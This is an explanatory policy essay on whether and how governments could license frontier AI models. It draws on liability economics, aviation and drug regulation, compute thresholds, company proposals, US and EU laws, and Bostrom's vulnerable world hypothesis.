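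Amodei is less admiring of drug regulators when he discusses medicines that AI may help discover. He notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to win American or European approval, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work and that many are unsafe. He fears that the number of new drugs will overwhelm regulators, and wants them to accept computer simulations in place of some trials. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so a review anywhere near as long as a drug's would amount to a ban. Licensing models the way drugs are licensed would therefore require a much faster procedure.

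### Harm that a company could not pay for

Licensing has to do better than liability, the main alternative. Shavell's four considerations in choosing between them were knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative cost. Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that getting each dollar to a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses.

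Ability to pay carries most of the weight in an argument about catastrophe. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put it in mathematical form. A company spends an amount x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The public interest is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

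The company sees a smaller sum. It has assets worth y, and victims sue it with probability q. It can't pay more than it owns, so it minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Unless victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full, it will take too little care.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. Even if the victims are certain to sue, the company can lose no more than $500 billion, so its expected payment is only $50 million. Further safety work that cost $200 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, so the public would want it done. But it would save the company only $25 million in expected payments, so a company that considered nothing else would skip it.

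A company whose assets are a twentieth of the possible damage bears only a twentieth of the expected harm, whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Liability would therefore give it too weak an incentive to take care, whichever experts are right about the probability of a catastrophe. The probability still matters for deciding how much care is worth paying for.

A richer company would expect to pay for a larger share of the harm. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, cites a reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. With the other numbers unchanged, a company of that size would expect to pay $200 million, still only a fifth of the expected harm. It would probably pay less, because much of an AI company's value lies in its prospects, which might not survive the catastrophe.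 The article argues that the law excuses shareholders from paying a company's debts on the assumption that victims can be compensated in some other way, and that no fund or insurance policy could compensate them for a catastrophe on this scale.

Higher damages would not solve the problem. If victims sue only half the time, a court can double the award to restore the incentive, as Shavell explains, but it can't collect money that the company doesn't have. The government could require every developer to hold enough assets to cover the worst case, which would exclude the company in the example. It could instead charge the company $1 billion, the expected harm, before release. The company could afford that, but the government would have to estimate both the probability and the damage, and a charge based on a bad estimate would also distort the company's decision.

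The example leaves out some reasons for care besides lawsuits, such as managers' concern for their company's reputation and the harm they would themselves suffer in a catastrophe. Regulation also has a weakness, which Shavell includes in the model. The authority can't observe how much harm each company might do, so it sets a single standard that suits the average risk. As a result, the safest companies spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little.

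For this reason, Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is generally best. Liability pushes the riskier companies beyond the minimum the rules require, so the authority can set that minimum lower. Liability adds nothing to the rules only when companies expect to pay for very little of the harm. An AI company could compensate the victims of a $5 billion computer attack, and the threat of having to do so might make it careful, but it could not compensate the victims of a pandemic. Shavell's analysis therefore supports requiring permission in advance for the very largest harms and relying on the courts to deter many of the smaller ones.

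An authority may know things developers don't, even though developers usually know their own models best. Shavell allows for this in an extension of his model, where the authority can correct companies that underestimate the danger. This could well happen with AI, since an intelligence agency, for example, may know more than a developer about which groups are trying to build weapons and what they still lack.

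### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove disastrous

Liability theory treats each release as a separate risk, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology whose dangers will become clear only with time. In their model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some sectors can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove language models once pupils rely on them, even if the models prove to harm learning. They also assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.

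People in this economy learn by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the probability of a disaster, the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and the damage it would then suffer. If the possible damage is large, adoption should start slowly, in the sectors where the technology could do least harm, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

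Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with rough numbers. They start with a 20 per cent probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters too. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. It costs each affected sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back to the old one. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the probability from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

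When the possible damage from a technology exceeds what it produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, because the damage rises with the technology's capabilities. It also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. If the possible damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

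Acemoglu and Lensman argue that private companies adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, because harmful uses can be profitable. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but would require detailed information about the damage. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption without changing its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a simpler rule that would let sectors with low possible damage use AI freely and make the others wait until a set date, when the risk should be clearer. They show that, under their assumptions, some rule of this kind always does better than no regulation.

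The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable, because the economic model's equation also implies that no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years at the lower growth rate, or the first nine at the higher one, and businesses already use AI widely. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. Their most questionable assumption is that people learn about the dangers at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If people discover many dangers only through use, waiting delays the discovery, and it may be better to experiment early in a few sectors where mistakes are easy to reverse. They also acknowledge that faster adoption could be right if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

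Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis supports caution more than it supports licensing models. They propose restricting where people use a technology, and they compare their proposal with the EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses. Supporters of the comparison with electricity could accept much of the proposal, but not its ban on some uses before anyone has shown harm. Like other rules on use, it would also do little to stop criminals.

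### One function or thousands

An aircraft has one function, carrying people or goods through the air, and engineers can test each way it might fail to do so. A general-purpose model has thousands of functions, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong, as Andrew Ng argued about electric motors. Anderljung and colleagues concede that exhaustively testing a model's possible tasks is nearly impossible.

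Supporters of licensing reply that the authority doesn't have to certify everything a model does. Amodei would confine both the tests and the power to block a release to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Examiners would check, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. That is still a hard question, but a much narrower one. Other laws and regulators could deal with whether the model gives good legal advice or marks essays fairly. Limiting the list of risks also makes it harder for officials to block a model because they dislike its politics.

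This answers the objection about breadth well, but the aircraft comparison fits some of the four risks better than others. Loss of control resembles a design fault, because the product does something its maker never intended. A cyberattack or a biological weapon requires someone to misuse the model, so the examiners have to judge how resourceful that person might be as well as how the model behaves. Their judgement can go out of date, because users may find new ways to draw out an ability or connect the model to better tools. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears after release.

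A short list can also omit the danger that matters most, as Amodei found with his own company's safety policy. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities, including producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader. Amodei's 2026 list omits this and includes automated research. A statute that fixed the earlier list would have required examiners to test for persuasion, and they would have needed new legislation to block a model for its ability to speed up AI research.

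## How a licence for an AI model would work

Suppose a company wants to train a language model with 200 billion parameters (also called weights) on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). *Certified Safe* describes in detail how a government could license such a model, using a process based mainly on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. In the paper, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would take the company through five phases: planning, applying to train, training, testing, and use after release. The company could not start a new phase until the agency had approved the previous one.

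### Which models need a licence

The company first has to find out whether the rule covers its model. Most proposals decide this by training compute. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

which for this model gives

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

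The model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and in the framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. It falls below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in *Certified Safe* and in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). To reach the higher threshold with the same number of parameters, the company would need to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens. Even doubling both the parameters and the tokens would bring the total to only 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

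Training compute also depends on the model's design. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards the total. If this model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and neither rule would apply.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and that a model with 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. A small model can also be trained on a large model's answers, and the small model's total leaves out the compute used to produce them. After training, better tools or more time to reason on each request can make a model more capable without increasing its training compute. The total also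 doesn't depend on the kind of data, so virus genomes count the same as novels. A harmless model can exceed the threshold simply because it is large.

Regulators of older technologies have less need of an indirect measure such as computing power. A new drug requires approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regardless of how much its developer spent on it, and a new airliner requires a certificate whatever its size. American nuclear rules do use quantities, and apply their strictest security to anyone who holds at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. But the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as programmers improve their methods, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

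These gaps matter less if the threshold is only a first filter. *Certified Safe* would let the agency examine a model slightly below the threshold, or one with a novel design. Anthropic expects dangerous models may need less compute in future and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The House's July text is less flexible because it lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Congress would have to pass a new law if dangerous models could be trained with less compute.

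Some proposals add a financial test to spare small developers. Anthropic's framework covers a company only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the company in the example earned $200 million and spent $400 million, its 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the compute threshold, but the framework would still not cover it, even though having less money would not make its model safer.

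### Permission to train

Suppose the company instead plans a larger model, with 600 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training would take 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, so under *Certified Safe* the company would need permission before it began. Its application would have to describe the model's design and data, the release plan, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres, and predict how well the model would perform at several points during training. A board of officials and independent machine learning experts would check the application.

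During training, the company would test saved copies of the model against these predictions. If the model did much better than expected, the agency could demand tighter security or pause the training. The company would have a financial reason to forecast honestly, because predicting too much ability would mean paying for security it didn't need, and predicting too little would risk a costly interruption.

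Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. Drug regulators step in later. A company can design and make a molecule without the FDA's approval, but it must submit its plans to the agency before testing the drug on people. The agency then has up to 30 days to review them.

An unapproved drug in a laboratory freezer poses little danger to the public. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a trained model could endanger the public even before approval, because thieves could copy it. However, requiring permission to train models would restrict research more than requiring permission to sell does.

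Such a rule needs a way to catch developers who never apply. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that large training runs may be hard to hide because they require huge purchases of chips, computing time and electricity. Companies that rent out data centres could notice an unreported training run. Detection works for the largest models but becomes harder as the compute needed for training falls.

### Requirements and tests

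While the model trains, the company and the agency would agree on a list of what the company must prove. For aircraft, the FAA calls such a list a certification basis. Its requirements can be exact. According to *Certified Safe*, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft.

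The agency would write a similar list for the model, and the company would plan at least one experiment for each requirement. The comparison with aircraft is weaker here. Engineers know that a climb gradient of 1.2 per cent matters because an aircraft that can't climb may hit something, but no one has an equally well-founded number for how many questions about viruses a model may answer. *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety if they miss something important, and suggests that the first versions rely more on general principles.

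A general principle is harder to test. For example, the agency might require that the model not substantially help someone attack a power grid. No single experiment could prove this, so the company would have to combine several results into a structured argument. The company might show that the model fails at certain steps of an attack, that its safeguards block requests for help with other steps, and that monitoring would catch an attacker who tried again. Makers of submarines, railways and aircraft engines already argue in this way that their products are safe.

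The company would run the experiments, using methods that future users might try to get more out of the model. If it planned to release the weights, for instance, it would have to test versions it had retrained to remove refusals. The agency would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones. FAA pilots likewise fly new aircraft themselves to check the manufacturer's results.

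If the model failed a requirement, the company could retrain it, but would then have to repeat much of the testing. It could instead ask for a narrower licence, perhaps to sell the model only to customers it had vetted. This would often be cheaper than retraining, so some companies would probably release a model with restrictions instead of fixing it.

### Boeing and delegated testing

Regulators rely heavily on the companies they supervise. Drug companies run their own clinical trials. The FAA, which has too few engineers to examine every part of every design, authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to certify parts on its behalf.

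The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. Boeing gave the aircraft new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

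The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. Boeing was in a hurry to sell the aircraft. Congress tightened the FAA's control over such employees later that year.

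*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's safety record as a reason to copy its methods, noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024. That figure excludes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes outside the United States, although the FAA had certified the design. The FAA's record is still very good, but the figure makes it look better than it is.

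An AI regulator would have the same problem, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would give the main evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and add yearly audits by private firms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and questioned the need for private auditors. Governments usually use them when officials have too many products to examine, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to organise and easier to keep independent. CAISI would still have to recruit many of its testers from the companies, and Khan notes that the blueprint proposes no rules to prevent conflicts of interest.

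Anthropic would let a developer choose any evaluator that has no financial interest in the developer. The company admits that developers may shop around for the most lenient one. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. The House's July text would require private verifiers to obtain a licence, and would revoke it if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. It would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That protection might persuade more firms to do the work, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

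### The decision and its deadline

Under *Certified Safe*, once the agency accepts the evidence, it issues a document that states exactly how the company may release the model. Any other use is illegal. The company has to wait until the agency finishes its review. To shorten the wait, the company would plan its tests during training and submit each result as soon as it was ready.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, CAISI would have to finish its evaluation by a date set in law. If it missed the date for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when the agency was busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission.

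American drug law once had a similar default. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections without testing whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before sale, but *Certified Safe* recounts that the law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide and held it up by repeatedly asking for more evidence, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and required proof that drugs worked.

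Kelsey succeeded despite the deadline because she could keep finding the application incomplete. Under OpenAI's blueprint, an official in the same position could publish her doubts, but the developer could still release the model.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

After a model's release, *Certified Safe* would require the company and the agency to repeat their tests with the newest methods of drawing out the model's abilities. The company would also have to report harmful incidents and tell the agency when it retrained the model. Inspectors would visit to check that the company was meeting the licence's conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further, keeping resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

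Drug companies' record gives regulators reason to doubt promises to do more tests later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Once a product is earning money, its maker has less reason to look for faults, and the agency finds it harder to withdraw.

Agencies can act quickly in an emergency. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft until engineers had inspected them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a comparable power to suspend a model's development, its release, the developer's internal use of it, or all three, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The House's text defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure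 more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

A developer that hosts its own model could obey such an order within hours. If the developer had released the weights, the order would also cover retrained versions and bind anyone who knew of the order and worked with the developer to evade it. But the developer could not recall copies that others had already downloaded, so almost all the requirements of a licence for an open-weight model have to apply before release.

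### Three designs

| | OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan reproduces it | Anthropic's framework | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable ones; the threshold is left open | Over 10^25 FLOP, from a developer with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Over 10^26 FLOP, with some discretion |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI that speeds up its own development | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three | Catastrophic harms, and others such as bias and misinformation |
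| Main tester | CAISI | The developer, with a review by an independent evaluator | The developer, while the agency watches and repeats some tests |
| Power to stop a release | None; CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides | Several options, including a ban on further releases after certain violations | Training and release are both illegal without permission |
| Limits on the agency | A deadline, after which the developer may release the model | Court approval, a fixed list of violations, equal treatment of developers | Written requirements agreed for each model |
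| Is it a licence? | No, it is mandatory testing | No, though it can include a power to block | Yes |

Anthropic's framework is looser than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests, because it would let a developer release a model unless the government found a violation. Violations include failing to publish a required report, hiring an unqualified evaluator, and releasing a model that the developer or the evaluator finds to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The evaluator would review a general risk report published every six months. Unless a legislature also required a review before each release, a dangerous model could be in use for months before an outsider assessed it.

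The framework does more than the other two designs to prevent officials from abusing their power. One of its options would forbid the regulator to act on its own assessment of risk, so that it couldn't punish a company for political reasons by declaring its model dangerous. But if the evaluator missed a danger that an intelligence agency knew about, the regulator might have no legal grounds to act. Anthropic presents these safeguards as options for legislators to combine, and legislators could make an exception for emergencies.

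OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override those that cover the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework. Khan warns that Congress could abolish the state rules in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests that would replace them.

### Which laws and bills are licences

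The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so it would cover a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine the model, fine the developer, and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model, so these rules are not a licence.

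California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

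*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

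The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, comes close to licensing. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

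Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version requires large developers to register, which is easily confused with licensing. They could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers only the company's name, owners, addresses and contacts, and the House's text gives officials no power to reject it because the model is unsafe. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also lists a yearly independent audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The July version would license only the verifiers.

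| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Government's power over a release | Licence for models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Can require restriction or withdrawal | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No approval needed | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No approval needed | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No approval needed | No |
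| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Could block a dangerous model | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Could block a model after government tests | Nearly |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval needed before release | Yes |

The bills' treatment of state law has also changed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, the July version would have moved frontier safety regulation from the three states to the federal government. None of the three proposals from December would override stronger state laws. Under them, a developer might need a federal licence and still have to publish its safety framework in California.

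### An FDA for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether drug-style regulation could work for frontier AI. They argue that the FDA's power comes from combining required tests with a veto. Because the FDA can refuse approval, companies run more tests than they otherwise would and follow the agency's methods. Most of a drug company's profits come from its newest products, so it also wants to keep the trust of the officials who will judge its next drug. AI companies replace their models faster than drug companies replace their drugs, so they might have an even stronger reason to cooperate.

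But an AI model is harder to define than a drug. Patients who take the same drug receive the same molecule, so doctors can pool patients' results to learn about its risks. A model may have thousands of versions, because customers retrain it, connect it to tools or add their own safeguards. An accident with one version may reveal little about another, and the agency has to decide which changes create a new product.

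The European Commission's guidelines show how difficult this is. They generally treat a company that modifies another developer's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would miss the kind of retraining Howard described, which takes little compute, but one low enough to catch it would also cover a huge number of harmless adjustments.

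Carpenter and Ezell's second objection is that the risks of AI are more uncertain than those of drugs. Drug regulators know many of the ways medicines hurt people. They can measure liver damage, for example, and estimate its probability from trials with many patients. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI disasters, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also make, and experts may fail to think of the worst one. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

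An AI model can also harm people who never used it. A bad drug mainly hurts the patients who take it, so a country can protect its own patients by refusing to approve it. But a model trained abroad could help someone attack computers anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to coordinate their rules for AI far more than they do for medicines.

Enforcement depends on institutions that don't yet exist for AI. A company selling an unapproved drug must get past doctors, pharmacists and insurers, but someone who wants an unapproved model may only need to download it. Banks are easier to supervise because they report hundreds of figures to regulators every quarter. American government agencies also employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable group of officials supervises AI developers.

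Carpenter and Ezell think licensing may still be possible despite these problems. Frontier training is expensive, which may keep the number of companies small enough to supervise. Regulators could use lighter rules to learn how to define a model, check a test and investigate an incident before they have to decide on approvals. Drug regulation also developed in stages. From 1906 the US federal government could remove dangerous medicines from sale, but it gained a veto over new drugs only in the 1930s, and progress in pharmacology and statistics later improved its decisions. Competition between countries need not weaken standards either. European drug regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA, but they became stricter, and the FDA did not lower its standards to match theirs.

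The FDA also learned to approve some drugs on indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, when waiting to see whether patients lived longer would take years. An AI regulator would need similar early signs of danger, and evidence that they predict harm. These are not yet available for every risk. Two years after Carpenter and Ezell's paper, Khan found no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, both of which OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate.

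This supports starting with registration, incident reports and required tests, and adding a veto for each risk as the tests for it become reliable. The main difficulty with this gradual approach, which Carpenter and Ezell mention, is that the worst disasters people fear from AI might leave society unable to change its laws afterwards, whereas drug regulators were able to learn from disasters that killed or injured many people. An emergency power to suspend a model, as in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce this risk in the meantime, as long as officials recognised the danger in time and the developer still controlled the weights.

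## The case for restricting the dangerous capability itself

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind reactors and atomic bombs. Physicists later learned that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

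Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them about it. If the US government had closed every university physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Police could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity.

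People who want to restrict AI's most dangerous abilities fear that a cheap, widely available model could let one person kill millions. They want to control that ability while it is still scarce.

### How many attackers it takes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

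- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts;
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems that require them to cooperate;
- people have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the few people willing to cause it the "apocalyptic residual". The easy bomb is an example of his Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that these few people make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear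 bomb, but probably not if the same team could make a disease that killed billions.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people, and the threat of prison would not deter them. But if only 100,000 people could obtain the technology, and they were no more likely than average to belong to the group, the expected number of members among them would be 0.1 at a rate of one in a million. This is the basic argument for restricting access, although destructive people would try harder than others to get it.

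A restriction has to be very tight to achieve much. Suppose 10,000 people are willing and able to attack, and nobody knows how many attacks would devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the required number is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of

log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 0.075

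or 7.5 per cent. Bostrom, who applies this reasoning to reducing the number of people with destructive motives, suggests 5 or 10 per cent. Reducing the attackers from 10,000 to ten would prevent devastation with a probability of 75 per cent. A control that half of all determined people can evade would therefore do little against this kind of threat, though it could still prevent many smaller crimes.

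### Bostrom's remedies and his critics

Bostrom considers four general remedies. He rejects halting all technological development as unrealistic and itself disastrous, and he doubts that anyone could change human motives enough to prevent an attack, since so few people would be needed to carry one out. That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when the AI detects something suspicious. He estimates that, at about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Stronger global governance would also be needed, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere.

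He doesn't conclude that governments should build this system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government could fall under the control of a bad ideology with no rival left to show a better way. But he points out that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning.

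In 2018, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias. He objected that nobody had produced data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage over time. He also feared that policy designed around extreme cases would be bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of a trend is good evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but weaker evidence against the sudden discovery that Bostrom worries about.

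Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what counts as a threat to humanity. They fear that emergency powers would go to a global security elite, which would present its own interests as everyone's. Surveillance might also create some of the people it was meant to catch, as Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Her story makes the effect believable, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how common the effect is. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, identify those that could destroy civilization, and leave them undeveloped. That would be hard for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

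These objections apply mainly to universal surveillance, which Bostrom considers for a world where the means of destruction are already everywhere. His more limited measures have fewer drawbacks. He would screen the staff of certain biology laboratories, restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, and slow down dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them. He writes that restricting materials works well unless they are too common to control. Whether it can work for AI depends on whether dangerous models need anything as scarce as plutonium.

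### Chips and weights compared with uranium

Governments prevent people from making crude nuclear bombs mainly by controlling plutonium. Energy is not what makes nuclear weapons scarce. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The design is not always the obstacle either. Nielsen cites the American weapons designer Ted Taylor, who said that someone who already had the plutonium could make a crude bomb with explosives and a few things from a hardware shop.

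In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find one close parallel in AI. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, few countries can make them, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is therefore too strong when applied to training. But Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences matter more than the similarities.

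| What makes nuclear control possible | Nearest equivalent in AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs need scarce material | Training needs many advanced chips | Running or altering a finished model takes far fewer |
| Power stations can use fuel that is not enriched to bomb grade | None | The same model can help a chemist design a drug or a nerve agent |
| Intelligence agencies can notice shipments of reactors, fuel and centrifuges | Guarded model weights | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them as a file |
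| Few states have nuclear weapons | Few companies train frontier models | In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two |

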